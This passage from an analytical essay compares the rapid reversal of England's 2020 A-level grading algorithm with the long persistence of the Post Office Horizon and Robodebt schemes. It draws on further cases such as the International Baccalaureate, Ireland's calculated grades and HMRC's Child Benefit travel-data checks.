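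The available polling suggests the public saw students as blameless. On results day, YouGov (2020) asked 4,949 British adults how much sympathy they had for A-level students whose schooling and grading had been disrupted, and 74% chose one of the two most sympathetic answers. The question covered lost schooling as well as grades, so it does not measure opinion of the algorithm. Four days later, 75% of 2,384 adults told YouGov (2020) that the government had handled the results badly, and 6% said well. The government reversed course that day, so the 75% probably includes people who disliked the reversal.

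Public sympathy for students coexisted with concern about grade inflation. On 17 August YouGov (2020) also asked whether it was worse for many pupils to get better results than they would probably have achieved, or worse ones. In response, 47% said the two were equally bad, 32% said worse results and 10% said better results. Ofqual's argument for maintaining standards could therefore have appealed to many people, even on the day it backed down.

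Heaton and colleagues analysed who did what to whom in tweets posted between 12 August and 3 September. Users usually wrote about the algorithm as if it had acted by itself, for example by ruining lives or denying places. After 17 August they wrote increasingly about Ofqual, ministers and Johnson. They mostly described students as people to whom something had happened. The finding about the algorithm is unsurprising, since the researchers had searched for tweets containing the word "algorithm". The finding about students is more useful, because the search did not exclude posts that blamed them. But grammar is an indirect guide to what people think, and Twitter users are not typical of the public.

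Many university applicants expected unfair treatment before the grades arrived. In April, 72% thought the grading system was less fair than in a normal year, and 43% expected it to harm their results, according to *A Level Results & University Access 2020* (2020), a briefing by the Sutton Trust, an education charity. That same spring, 89% of respondents to Ofqual's consultation supported its aims.

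Subpostmasters started with much more goodwill. They ran a public service, handled their neighbours' pensions and were often the best-known people in the village. Neighbours helped Jo Hamilton raise the money the Post Office demanded, and dozens of villagers came to court in 2008 to support her. Their support may have helped keep her out of prison, but her conviction stood until 2021. The Post Office's investigators had no reason to ask what the village thought of her, and she had pleaded guilty.

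Other subpostmasters lost that goodwill when they were accused. Seema Misra told the public inquiry that local people beat up her husband after her conviction. Other families said neighbours shunned them or called them thieves, and Lee Castleton's children were bullied at school. A good local reputation also could not help a subpostmaster with officials in London who had never visited the branch. Those officials might have listened to a national body, but the National Federation of SubPostmasters defended Horizon for years. Mr Justice Fraser found that the federation was not independent of the Post Office, which funded it.

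Hamilton's standing in her village eventually helped her. Her MP, James Arbuthnot, took up her case and later led the group of MPs whose pressure produced the Second Sight review. The review came about nine years after her first large shortfalls and did not end the Post Office's reliance on Horizon. In 2020, a student's parents could reach their MP within a day, and the MP did not first have to decide whether the student had committed theft.

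### The argument about class

One popular explanation of the reversal is that the model hurt middle-class children, whose parents know how to complain. Some evidence supports this. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) found that, at grades A and A*, the model cut better-off students' estimates by more than poorer students'. These grades decide places at the most selective universities, so well-off families had a good deal at stake.

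Students with a graduate parent also gained more from the change to school grades. In the survey by Anders and colleagues, they were 17 percentage points more likely to say that their school's grade was higher than the calculated one. The gap was still 15 points after the researchers allowed for earlier results and other differences in background. Only 300 respondents had been due to take A levels, all had originally attended state schools, and they reported their own grades. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was the type of school, lobbying by parents or teachers' unconscious bias. They found no difference between students on free school meals and the rest.

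Vocational students, who are more likely than A-level students to come from poorer homes, had to wait longer because Ofqual's board turned to their qualifications only after it had settled the A levels. This suggests that the board put A-level students' complaints first, although most vocational qualifications had not used the A-level model.

However, the model also lowered poorer students' grades, by some measures more than richer students'. Carr's *A level results 2020* reported on results day that Ofqual had admitted poorer students were more likely to have lost grades. Their share of grades at C or above was cut by about two percentage points more than that of the least deprived students. The students at greatest risk, strong candidates at weak schools, were unlikely to have the most influential parents. Independent schools do have such parents, and they gained more top grades than any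 other type of school. If the richest parents had decided by self-interest, many would have had reason to keep the model.

Much of the public argument was about fairness to the poor. Widely shared tweets complained that the model favoured private schools and punished the disadvantaged. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) quoted Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's deputy chief regulator, insisting that there had been "no bias in the model this year" because each group's results were close to those of earlier years. She was largely right. Ofqual's later analysis, reproduced in FE News' *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (2020), concluded that the calculated grades would have kept the usual differences between groups more closely than the schools' grades did. But this was a poor defence to people who objected to those differences. Kernohan's *A level inequality is baked in, not a 2020 phenomenon*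 argues that these inequalities long predate the model.

The Scottish adjustment lowered results in the most deprived communities by more than twice as much as in the most affluent, a far wider gap than in England. If influential parents decided such disputes, Scottish ministers should have found it easier to hold out than English ones. Scottish ministers gave way after seven days and Ofqual after four. This is only a rough test, because affluent Scottish students lost grades too, and no grading model has hurt only the poor.

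There is no direct evidence that parents' lobbying decided the vote in England. Ofqual's minutes mention public opinion and the exam boards' workload but not parents. However, the minutes are heavily redacted in places and would not record what ministers were hearing from constituents. Curtis Parfitt-Ford, the best-known challenger, went to a comprehensive school.

The evidence better supports a weaker version of the class argument. The model harmed students from rich and poor families on the same day, so those with the least influence had allies with complaints of their own. Robodebt also affected people outside the poorest groups, but only if they had once claimed a benefit. One of them, the nurse Madeleine Masterton, was presumed to owe the money despite her profession.

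## Speed, the cost of reversal and political exposure

On results day in August 2020, a student who needed AAB for a university place and received calculated grades of ABB could lose the place within hours. Universities often accept applicants who narrowly miss the required grades, and UCAS announced that morning that more applicants had secured places than at the same point in 2019. But the most competitive courses had little room for leniency, because enough other applicants had met their conditions.

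A student who had lost a first-choice place could take the insurance place, if the grades allowed it, or look for a vacancy in Clearing. Accepting a vacancy meant giving up the original course, but a student who waited for an appeal would probably lose the vacancy to someone else. Even if mock appeals had finished by 7 September, as Williamson wanted, some students would have had only two or three weeks to arrange a move and start a degree.

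The government originally expected the autumn exams to protect these students. In the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), the transcript of a hearing on 2 September, Taylor said there was a strong belief in the spring that the exams would compensate anyone with a wrong grade, because universities could hold places open until January. Schools then stayed closed for longer than expected, and nobody arranged late entry to university. By July, he said, the exams were no longer a reasonable alternative. Taylor had an interest in pointing to other people's omissions, but a senior DfE official had raised the same difficulty in March. The department kept the calculated grades even though the autumn exams, which had made them tolerable, were no longer a workable safeguard.

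By 17 August some of the damage was hard to undo. UCAS estimated that about 15,000 applicants rejected by their first-choice university now met its conditions. Times Higher Education's *Government agrees to fund extra medical places in England* (2020) reported that courses in medicine, dentistry, veterinary science and teaching had filled when the first results came out. Other students had already accepted places elsewhere, and The Herald reported that the reversal came too late for many of them.

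### Harm without a deadline

The Post Office and other prosecutors brought about 1,000 cases over 16 years, a little more than one a week. An investigator or lawyer dealt with one branch at a time, so nobody at the Post Office ever had to decide on a single day whether 1,000 people should go to court. Earlier convictions also made the next case look stronger.

Robodebt moved much faster, raising false debts against about 2,500 people a week on average. By January 2017 the debts were causing widespread anger, but the department only adjusted its letters and procedures and kept the scheme running. It could do so partly because there was no deadline after which a correction would be useless. A claimant could always ask for another review, and the department could recalculate a debt or refund the money. This made little difference to someone who had lost a tax refund or lived for months with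 debt collectors calling, but it let officials treat each error as something they could fix later.

A student whose course began in September had little use for a correct grade in December. The September start explains why Ofqual and the DfE had to settle the matter that week, but not why they settled it in the students' favour. If they had held out until October, most of the students would have started other courses or made plans for the year. Fewer people would then have been pressing for new grades, and the original decision might have been easier to defend.

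### What it cost to give way

The exam boards already held two grades for almost every student. Once Ofqual had voted, they only had to issue the higher one, without anyone gathering evidence or judging students' work. Neither of the other two bodies had a replacement ready.

| Output | Available replacement | What its issuer had to give up or admit | Who else bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grades | The school's estimate, already on file | Results in line with earlier years | Universities, and applicants from other years |
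| Horizon shortfalls | None without investigating each branch | Money collected, past convictions, its claim that the software was reliable | Taxpayers, who funded most of the compensation |
| Robodebt debts | Pay records, which the department had stopped routinely collecting | Expected savings, money collected, its claim that the method was lawful | Taxpayers |

The reversal still destroyed most of the comparability between grades that Ofqual had spent five months trying to protect. The Institute for Government, a think tank, notes that there was no time to moderate the schools' grades after the government abandoned the algorithm. Students who had taken exams in 2019, or would compete for places in 2021, would now be compared with students who had received much more generous grades. But few of them were likely to protest in August 2020, and neither Ofqual nor the DfE had to pay them anything.

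Universities bore the most immediate cost. In June the government had temporarily capped each English university's recruitment of home undergraduates at about 5% above its forecast. Universities UK, which represents the institutions, told Tes that the cap was meant to keep recruitment stable and prevent further financial hardship. Without it, popular universities could recruit students who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, each paying up to £9,250 a year in fees.

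Williamson lifted the cap on student numbers on the day of the reversal and said universities would face no penalty for exceeding it, according to Research Professional News' *Limits on student numbers for next year are dropped*. He expected them "to go above and beyond" to honour their offers. A university that had filled a course using the first set of grades now had to find room for applicants who qualified under the second. Less popular universities could lose students they had counted on, and Universities UK urgently asked what financial support the government would give them. Times Higher Education's *U-turn on A-level grades leaves university admissions in disarray* (2020) reported that universities also warned they might not find a place for every eligible student.

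Medicine and several other subjects had separate limits, partly because the government pays some of the cost of teaching them. Ministers lifted those limits three days later and promised extra money. Under the final arrangement, students who met the conditions could go to their first-choice university, but if the course was full the university could offer "an alternative course or a deferred place", according to PoliticsHome's *Government lifts cap on medical courses*. Covid restrictions also limited how far universities could expand, and Times Higher Education reported that students on heavily subscribed courses would probably have to wait until 2021, even though the reversal was supposed to help them.

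David Simmonds, a Conservative member of the education committee, said at the September hearing that he was by then receiving far more complaints about the consequences of the reversal than about the original A-level results. The reversal had moved much of the problem from the exam system to the universities, which had less say in the decision.

The Australian government could not pass the cost on in this way. It had budgeted in 2015 for savings of about A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures that included Robodebt, so dropping the scheme would have left a gap in the budget. Every debt based on averaging alone had the same legal flaw, so admitting it in one case meant accepting that hundreds of thousands of people might be owed money. While the department quietly accepted individual tribunal rulings, it kept the expected savings and most of the money it had collected.

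Doubting Horizon threatened the Post Office's old cases as well as its future income. In 2010 Rod Ismay advised that the company would have to stop all its prosecutions if it seemed to doubt its own system, which shows that managers understood the risk. The compensation bill eventually grew so large that the government had to fund most of it.

The cost of reversal explains the later years of both schemes better than their beginnings. In 2004 the Post Office had a joint expert's opinion that the technology in the Cleveleys branch was defective, and it had brought far fewer prosecutions than it would by 2015. It could have investigated then at a fraction of the eventual cost, but it went on prosecuting. In late 2014 the Australian government had legal advice against averaging and had not yet raised any debts under the new scheme. Abandoning it would have cost only the savings the government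 hoped for, but the government went ahead.

### Who had to answer for the grades

Williamson had ordered the grades and spent the days after their release defending them. Boris Johnson had called them "robust". The Commons was in recess until September and the government had a majority of 80, so no vote could force either man to change course. But Conservative MPs were hearing from constituents, and some criticised the grades publicly over the weekend. Kenneth Baker, a Conservative former education secretary, urged the government to postpone the GCSE results. On the morning of the reversal Penny Mordaunt, a serving minister, said she would speak to the DfE about the students who had lost out.

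Conservatives on the education committee were still angry in September. Tom Hunt told Taylor it was hard to see how anyone had thought a rule so favourable to private schools would win public support. David Johnston said parts of the affair had "the feel of a slow-moving car crash". Their remarks show how little support Williamson could have expected from his own side if the dispute had lasted until Parliament returned, though they came too late to have caused the reversal.

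John Swinney, the Scottish education secretary, was at greater political risk than Williamson. The Scottish National Party had no majority, and Scottish Labour had tabled a motion of no confidence in him. He restored the teachers' estimates two days before the vote and survived it with the support of the Scottish Greens, who had demanded the change. The Scottish decision therefore had a political cause that did not exist at Westminster, but it still left Williamson defending a policy that another UK government had just abandoned.

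Simon Case, then the most senior civil servant in Johnson's office, told the public inquiry that after the Scottish results came out, some ministers and officials in London had asked whether England was ready (Booth, *Civil service boss*). In her note to Johnson, MacNamara called Scotland a "dress rehearsal" and criticised Downing Street, the Cabinet Office and the DfE for not acting on it.

Ofqual had drawn a narrower lesson from Scotland. Taylor told the education committee that the first complaints there were about unfairness to deprived communities, and that Ofqual was confident its own model did not penalise them unfairly. This was a reasonable answer to a charge of bias, but it did not address the objection of students who refused to accept that a statistical model could take away a grade their teachers had given them.

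### Independence as a shield and an obstacle

Williamson told the House of Commons Education Committee on 16 September that Ofqual was technically "more answerable to you than they are to me" (*Oral evidence*, 2020). Two weeks earlier, Taylor had said that ministers decided policy and Ofqual had to carry it out unless it directly contradicted the regulator's legal duties.

The arrangement protected Williamson when something went wrong. The London Economic reported that when Sally Collier resigned as chief regulator, he said the decision was between her and Ofqual's board. When Robert Halfon, the committee's chair, repeatedly asked him whether Ofqual or his own officials had got it wrong, he replied by describing the broad support for calculated grades. But he wanted some credit for the change to school grades, and Taylor publicly demanded that he stop taking it, according to Schools Week's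 *Roger Taylor*.

Ofqual's independence was an obstacle during the crisis, because Williamson had to negotiate with a board that met separately and sometimes refused him. He feared that its members would resign if he imposed the schools' grades. A former adviser told Schools Week that some board members attempted "an organised resignation" when the government cancelled exams again in January 2021. The adviser was anonymous and critical of the board, but if the account is right, Williamson's fear the previous summer had some basis.

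Ofqual's independence also made it easier for the government to give way. Once the board had voted to use the schools' grades, Williamson could tell MPs that Ofqual's advice had changed because no appeals system could have coped with the number of students who needed to appeal. A minister who had personally designed the grading system would have found it harder to blame new advice.

### Ministers at a distance, and ministers with something to gain

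The government owned the Post Office, but ministers did not run it. In May 2010 Edward Davey, the minister responsible for postal affairs, turned down Alan Bates's request for a meeting, explaining that the government kept an arm's-length relationship with the company. He agreed to meet Bates later that year. Davey and other former ministers have since said that the Post Office misled them. That may well be true, but the arrangement also let a minister answer a complaint about Horizon by passing on what the company said about it. Responsibility moved between junior ministers, none of whom had introduced the software or announced its results.

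That changed after the television drama in January 2024. With a general election approaching, the government took less than five months to pass a law quashing convictions, some more than 20 years old. The law is evidence of how fast ministers can act under pressure, but it doesn't explain why Horizon lost its authority, which the High Court had already ended in 2019.

Robodebt ministers were much closer to their system, and for several years this encouraged them to defend it. In January 2015 Scott Morrison, the social services minister who authorised its development, said Australia needed a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Alan Tudge's warning about prison the following year fitted this message. Supporters could see each news story about debts as evidence that the government was protecting taxpayers' money, and the savings helped its budget. Criticism came mainly from claimants, lawyers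 and opposition politicians, so it did ministers little harm among their own voters.

Williamson had no comparable reward. Few people thank a minister for preventing grade inflation, and the YouGov poll taken on the day of the reversal suggests that only a tenth of the public saw grades that were too high as the worse problem. Meanwhile, tens of thousands of families had a specific complaint. This answers the question that Robodebt raised about political exposure. A minister's close personal involvement can keep a computer's output in force when defending it wins support, but gives the minister a reason to drop it when defending it only loses support.

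### The "mutant algorithm"

On 26 August Johnson told pupils at a school in Coalville, Leicestershire, that "a mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades, according to TheJournal.ie (2020). The exam boards had run the calculation that Ofqual designed, and it had lowered grades because Williamson had asked for results similar to previous years'. Johnson's phrase wrongly implied that the model had changed by accident.

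Johnson had other explanations available. In a note dated two days before the speech, MacNamara blamed the decision to put resisting grade inflation first, a department that had not taken enough responsibility for the problem, and officials at the centre of government who had failed to hold the DfE and Ofqual to account. BBC News reported from the inquiry that on 21 August Johnson had messaged his advisers Dominic Cummings and Lee Cain to say that the DfE needed a new permanent secretary and "better ministers", and that he was in a "thoroughly homicidal mood".

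The permanent secretary, Jonathan Slater, lost his job on the day of the Coalville speech, one day after Collier resigned. The announcement, *Susan Acland-Hood made Acting Permanent Secretary at the Department for Education*, said Johnson had concluded that the department needed "fresh official leadership". Slater had been due to leave the following spring. BBC News' *Chief education civil servant Jonathan Slater sacked after exams row* reported that he was the fifth permanent secretary to leave in six months. It also quoted a civil service union accusing Downing Street of discarding officials to avoid scrutiny. Labour said ministers were using the regulator as a "fall guy", according to PoliticsHome's *Boris Johnson claims A-Level and GCSE results crisis was caused by*.

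Williamson stayed in office until September 2021. At the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), lead counsel asked Johnson whether he should have dismissed Williamson, and Johnson said there was no point in speculating. He called the department's pandemic work under Williamson "pretty heroic". He accepted that "the algorithm plainly was a disaster" and took responsibility for the wrong initial model, but said he had not been expert enough to judge whether it would work. He said he did not remember hearing about Jon Coles's objections before the results. MacNamara had suggested a formal inquiry into what went wrong, but Johnson held none because he thought the lesson was obvious.

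Taylor's account has stayed much the same, though he became harsher about the policy. In September 2020 he told MPs that the blame lay "with us collectively", meaning everyone who had failed to design an acceptable way of awarding grades. The following June, The National reported, he called the decision to allocate university places on the basis of an estimate "hopelessly naive" and said universities should have created more places for the following year. To his knowledge, nobody had seriously considered that option, but the government ended up with something like it. Schools Week quoted him as saying the mistakes "were made by humans, not machines".

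In *An A\*, in Reputation Management?*, Dennis Sherwood, who had criticised the model before results day, compared Taylor's report to a loser's version of history, which usually amounts to "it wasn't my fault".

Williamson changed his mind about the policy. In September 2020 he told MPs that moderated grades had been the right approach and that inconsistent results had undermined public confidence. By October 2025 he thought that any system that overruled the teachers who knew the students would have seemed unjust, including the version Coles wanted. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that there had been "too much of a collective groupthink" across the UK, and that the DfE should take direct control of grading in another emergency. His claim of groupthink spreads the blame widely, though moderation did have wide support at the time.

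### A faulty model or an impossible task

Roger Taylor, the former chair of Ofqual, argued in an op-ed that the algorithm worked as designed and that "the unfairness lay in what it was asked to do" (Taylor, 2021). People with less reason to defend Ofqual have said much the same. The inquiry's counsel put it to Williamson that the model was "doing what it said on the tin". Williamson's former adviser, Angus Walker, told Schools Week that the system had worked as intended but had produced "oddities".

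Critics of the design can point to three results that Williamson's direction did not require: the outliers, the advantage that the small-class rule gave independent schools, and the student with a D in maths and an A in further maths. Ofqual also knew about errors it chose not to correct. According to Tes, Taylor's 2021 report suggests that more than 14,000 grades may have been "obviously wrong". In 2020 he had told MPs that the problem of strong students at weak schools affected about 0.2% of grades, which would be about 1,400 at A level. The larger figure may include GCSEs or use a broader definition of a wrong grade.

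Ofqual had considered limiting how far the calculated grade could differ from the school's estimate. Based on the published A-level figures, preventing any grade from falling more than one step below the estimate would have raised about 25,000 grades. Good Law Project's client Michael, whose school estimated BBB, would have received CCC instead of EEE. Lawyers and journalists would have had far fewer shocking examples. But about 281,000 grades would still have been below the school's estimate, and many students with offers of ABB would still have missed them by one grade.

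Taylor also cites the failure of similar models in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Wales and Northern Ireland are weak evidence because their decisions were not independent. Their governments gave way within days of the Scottish reversal and amid the uproar in England. Scotland is a better test. The SQA lowered about a quarter of its teachers' estimates, compared with nearly four in ten in England, and still had to restore them after a week. The Scottish model also lowered results much more in deprived areas, which was a separate fault, but the Scottish case suggests that a gentler model would not have saved the policy.

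The Institute for Government blames poor implementation and communication. Ofqual could have explained the model earlier and more clearly, but Michelle Meadows, then its deputy chief regulator, told Schools Week that people would have been less positive in the consultation if they had understood the model's impact. Better communication in April might therefore have produced more opposition.

Taylor is probably right that a better algorithm would have failed too. That is only a partial defence of Ofqual, because it could have refused the task, and it chose the details that made the results look absurd as well as harsh.

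### What could have ended the model without the rest

The exam boards had held the schools' estimated grades since June, yet ministers and Ofqual defended the model for two months, so having a replacement ready was not enough by itself to end it. Without the estimates, however, the model would almost certainly have lasted longer than four days after results day. There was no time to build a revised model, and many students had no usable mock results, so ministers would probably have had to ask universities to hold places open while someone worked out new grades.

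University deadlines made the protests urgent, but those deadlines were set long before results day. If Scotland had kept its moderated grades and the government had faced little criticism, Ofqual would have kept its narrow appeals process, most appeals would have failed, and courses would have started on time. Students might still have won in court, though perhaps too late for any of them to start a course that autumn.

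Without a deadline, political pressure would have been the most likely thing to end the model. On 11 August, before any English student had a grade, it led the government to promise appeals based on mock exam results. Taylor told the education committee that these appeals were beginning to look as if they would in effect leave 85% or 90% of candidates with their school's estimate. He gave that rough figure from memory, and three days before the guidance came out Ofqual had no data on how many mock results were higher than the estimates. But if he was roughly right, the appeals would have replaced most of the model's lowered grades over the autumn, even without a deadline. Because time was short, Ofqual did in one evening what the appeals might have done over several months.

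To force a reversal, political pressure has to hurt the people defending the output. Australia's Robodebt scheme was in the news from January 2017, and the responsible ministers had to answer for it in interviews and in Parliament, but the government won the May 2019 election with the scheme still running.

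## Whether the same conditions explain other cases

Three cases cannot show which condition ended the authority of the exam grades, partly because the cases were picked by how they ended. The exam grades were included because they collapsed within days, and Horizon and Robodebt because they did not. Any feature found only in the exam case, such as the release of the grades in August, can therefore look like a cause.

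The exam case also differs from the other two on every condition. Nobody suspected the students of anything, they got their results on the same morning, university courses were filling, the boards held a second grade for nearly everyone, and Williamson gained nothing by defending the model. Dropping any one of these conditions would leave an explanation that fits the three cases just as well. Scotland's reversal after seven days doesn't help show which ones mattered, because the conditions there were much the same. Cases that combine the conditions differently are more useful.

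### The International Baccalaureate

The International Baccalaureate (IB) runs a school-leaving diploma that universities in many countries accept in place of national exams. It cancelled its written exams in March 2020 and calculated grades from coursework, schools' predictions and a factor it called "school context". Its examiners marked every piece of coursework, more than 920,000, instead of checking samples as usual. In July it issued results to 174,355 students in 152 countries, according to Relocate Magazine's *Class of 2020 celebrates International Baccalaureate results* (2020).

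School context caused much of the trouble with the International Baccalaureate (IB) grades. The *IB update on May 2020 Diploma Programme and Career-related Programme results* says that school context did not reflect how earlier students at a school had performed, only how their predictions and coursework had related to their final results. Norway's data protection regulator, however, thought that a good student at a school without a record of high scores would get a lower grade. Outsiders could not settle the point because, according to Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities*, the IB declined to publish the model and denied that it was an algorithm.

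Students immediately complained that they had lost university places. The IB replied that the average final score had risen slightly, from 29.62 to 29.90, as Times Higher Education's *Controversy erupts over final International Baccalaureate results* reported. Ofqual made much the same defence a month later, and it also did little to help individual students.

On 14 July, nine days after the results, the IB invited schools to submit evidence that grades were wrong, and about 700 of 3,020 did. On 17 August it issued revised grades. The coursework grade became the final grade unless it was two or more grades above the school's prediction, and nobody's grade went down. A student with a prediction of 6, a coursework grade of 5 and an original grade of 4 (out of 7) moved up to a 5. But a student with a prediction of 4, a coursework grade of 6 and an original grade of 4 stayed on a 4. David James,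 deputy head of an English independent school, called such anomalies worrying in Tes' *IB offers new grades to tackle ‘algorithm’ controversy* (2020).

The IB therefore had a better replacement than Ofqual did. Examiners had marked the coursework to a common standard before results day, whereas the English estimates rested on each school's own judgement. The IB also had a good reason not to use predictions alone, because schools had predicted 35.4% more 7s than usual, according to its *May 2020 Diploma Programme and Career-related Programme Results Adjustment FAQ*. Yet it took 43 days to change its results, compared with four in England, so having a replacement available does not explain why England reversed its decision so quickly.

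Clare O'Hare and Abena Amparbeng suggest that the IB's delay arose partly because it operates outside any national education system, so students had no single politician to hold responsible and found it harder to protest together (*How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*). Another possible reason is that the IB issued its results more than five weeks before the A-level results, so its students had longer until their courses began. Schools could see the revised IB grades on the morning of 17 August, hours before Ofqual announced its own reversal. Both bodies may have been running out of time before the autumn.

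The government pressure on the IB came from regulators and officials, not from a minister trying to save his own policy. The Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research wrote to ask how the grading differed from normal years. On 8 August Norway's data protection regulator issued a draft order telling the IB to redo its grades, which it considered unfair, inaccurate and not transparent. The IB had until 21 August to respond, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020). It revised the grades on 17 August. The IB mentioned discussions with regulators in its explanation but gave the schools' evidence as the main reason, and there is no way to tell which had more influence.

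### Ireland's calculated grades

Before issuing grades, Ireland dropped the feature that English students found hardest to accept, the use of each school's past results. Its scheme for the Leaving Certificate, the exam that ends secondary school, originally used results from the previous three years. In August 2020 the education minister, Norma Foley, directed officials to leave them out, and the government endorsed this on 1 September, according to The Irish Times' *High Court judge dismisses lead challenge over Leaving Cert calculated grades process*. England had abandoned its model two weeks earlier. The stated concern was that past results could give average students at good schools an unfair advantage (Greaney, 2021, *High Court dismisses legal challenge against Leaving Cert calculated grades process*).

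Officials still standardised the teachers' marks, and some students lost heavily. Freddie Sherry's teachers at Belvedere College in Dublin had estimated marks worth 542 points in the system that decides university entry in Ireland. Standardisation cut this to 487, and he missed a place to study pharmacy at Trinity College. His barrister told the High Court that a draft of the model had cut the usual high grades at one fee-paying school by up to 70% in some subjects once past results were excluded, and that schools with weak records had gained (O'Loughlin, in *Row over Leaving Cert grades reaches High Court*). A claimant's lawyer is likely to choose a striking example, but the direction of the change is unsurprising, because using past results favours students at strong schools and penalises strong students at weak ones.

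In March 2021 the Irish court ruled against Sherry, which had implications for more than 60 similar challenges. Irish Legal News' *Student fails to overturn calculated grades from the 2020 Leaving Certificate* reports that the judge thought it very hard to reproduce the fairness of anonymously marked exams. If well-connected families could always overturn a grading model, these students should have done better than most, so their defeat counts against the theory that class decided the English reversal, although a court is less open to lobbying than a minister.

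By the time of that judgment, the scheme had already survived software errors. Students received their grades on 7 September 2020, and officials published the technical details the same day, according to the Oireachtas (2020), the Irish parliament. On 30 September Foley announced two coding errors. The first, in a single line of code that an outside consultant had written, affected how the calculation used students' results from the Junior Cycle, the earlier stage of secondary school (Department of Education and Skills' *Leaving Certificate 2020* (2020)). An outside reviewer found a third error. On 3 October the department raised 6,870 grades for 6,100 students at 614 of 741 schools and exam centres, according to the Department of Education and Skills' *Statement from the Minister for Education Norma Foley TD*.

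Irish Examiner's *Further errors discovered with Leaving Cert code during review* reported that about one student in ten had received at least one grade that was too low, and that the department still stood by the system. The Journal reported that students whose grades were too high kept them, so the correction lowered nobody's grades. Like England, Ireland had a visible error, a deadline for university places, teachers' estimates on file and a minister who had to announce the mistake personally, but the Irish grades stood.

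The Irish department could fix its code, run the calculation again and keep everything else. Ofqual had no coding error to correct, so any fix meant giving up part of the design. A software fault was much more dangerous to the Post Office, which had relied on Horizon to convict people. Ireland's fault had left some students with a lower grade for less than four weeks, so the department risked little by admitting it.

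It is harder to say how much Ireland's earlier decision to drop past results helped. The scheme already had fewer obviously unjust cases to defend, but ministers also knew how the English and Scottish disputes had ended.

### Fraud accusations in Michigan and teacher scores in Houston

Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify benefit fraud automatically from 2013 to 2015. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found that it had wrongly targeted thousands of people, who then had to prove their innocence. Some went bankrupt or lost their homes. The state kept using it for two years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges.

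MiDAS is the case most similar to Robodebt. Both systems accused people who had claimed public money, and both kept running after the publicity. Redden and colleagues attribute the end of automated fraud assessment to pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit. Elsewhere they credit a 2017 state law that required staff to assess fraud themselves. Both explanations could be right if the agency stopped first and the law then prevented it from starting again. On either account, the effective pressure came from bodies that could compel the agency to act.

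In Houston, Texas, a legal challenge helped to end the use of a system that scored teachers. It succeeded because the teachers had been denied due process, meaning a fair procedure before a public body acts against someone. A court that objects to the procedure may not need to decide whether the scores are accurate. The English High Court, by contrast, had to examine Horizon's faults in detail before it could rule on the software. Subpostmasters and exam students could have made the same complaint about procedure, since neither group could inspect the evidence against them.

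### Child Benefit and the travel records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. People who move abroad usually lose the benefit, and some don't tell HMRC they have left. In August 2025 HMRC began using the Home Office's air travel records to find them. If the records suggested that a claimant had been away for 12 weeks or more, HMRC stopped the payments at once and asked for proof that the claimant lived in the UK, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The National Audit Office checks public spending for Parliament.

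The records were unreliable evidence of where people lived. They listed passengers who had planned to travel, including some who never boarded. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one such family, whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The records also covered only flights, so a person who flew out and came home by ferry appeared to have emigrated. So did people in Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and crossed the land border.

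HMRC knew that it should not rely on the records alone. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff had first checked the tax system for evidence that the claimant still had a job in the UK. HMRC then suspended payments to 3,656 people and found that 61% of them were not entitled to the money. The other 1,411 were entitled to it, but HMRC still judged that the pilot had exceeded its objectives.

For the full scheme, HMRC moved the employment check to the end of the process, because it had to use temporary staff who lacked the experience to carry it out. It also sent people who had travelled to most European countries a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The Home Office's search now went back five years instead of one, a change HMRC noticed only after the scheme had started. No single senior official was responsible for the scheme. By April 2026, HMRC had reached these results on the first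 23,794 suspensions:

| Result | Claimants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not entitled to the benefit | 9,010 | 38% |
| Entitled, after an enquiry | 8,829 | 37% |
| Payment restored after a check of tax records | 5,327 | 22% |
| Still undecided | 628 | 3% |

Published counts of people whose child benefit was wrongly suspended differ because they include different rows and dates. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives more than 8,000, which appears to leave out people the tax check cleared. The Detail's figure of about 13,700 probably comes from an earlier count. Adding the second and third rows gives 14,156, or 59%. That may be slightly too high, because the late tax check was less thorough than the one in the pilot, and HMRC had begun letting people confirm their residence by telephone without documents.

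The National Audit Office found that HMRC changed the process within two to four weeks of problems emerging. That period starts in mid-October, when calls from claimants and letters from MPs made the problem obvious, but the first suspensions dated from August. HMRC opened only about 2,000 cases in the first seven weeks, then increased the number sharply. It opened 5,240 in its busiest week, which began on 20 October, after it had realised something was wrong. It stopped opening cases at the end of October.

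HMRC restored 5,327 payments automatically by the middle of November. It had finished 76% of the cases in which people turned out to be entitled by then, and 93% by the end of December. A family whose payments stopped in September could therefore have waited two months or more. HMRC could not calculate the average wait.

This resembled Robodebt in many ways. An official body matched two sets of records, treated a mismatch as grounds for action and left claimants to prove it wrong. HMRC also had a financial reason to continue, since it expected the scheme to save £366 million over five years. It told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff opened each case and suspended the payments. But an official who stops a payment based only on a match is still deferring to it.

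HMRC nevertheless backed down in months rather than years. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reports that it and the Guardian exposed the suspensions in the autumn. A committee of MPs also raised concerns. Robodebt's critics received similar attention. The more important difference is that HMRC already held tax records that cleared many of the claimants, so it could restore their money with arrears without conceding that the whole scheme was unlawful. By April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people.

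HMRC still uses the travel records. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reported that HMRC had apologised and promised to give families a month to reply before stopping any payment. It restarted the scheme on those terms in March 2026, again checking employment first and initially taking on only 50 new cases a week. HMRC now treats a match only as a reason to ask a question, which is all the Home Office had said the data could support.

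### A study of 61 cancelled systems

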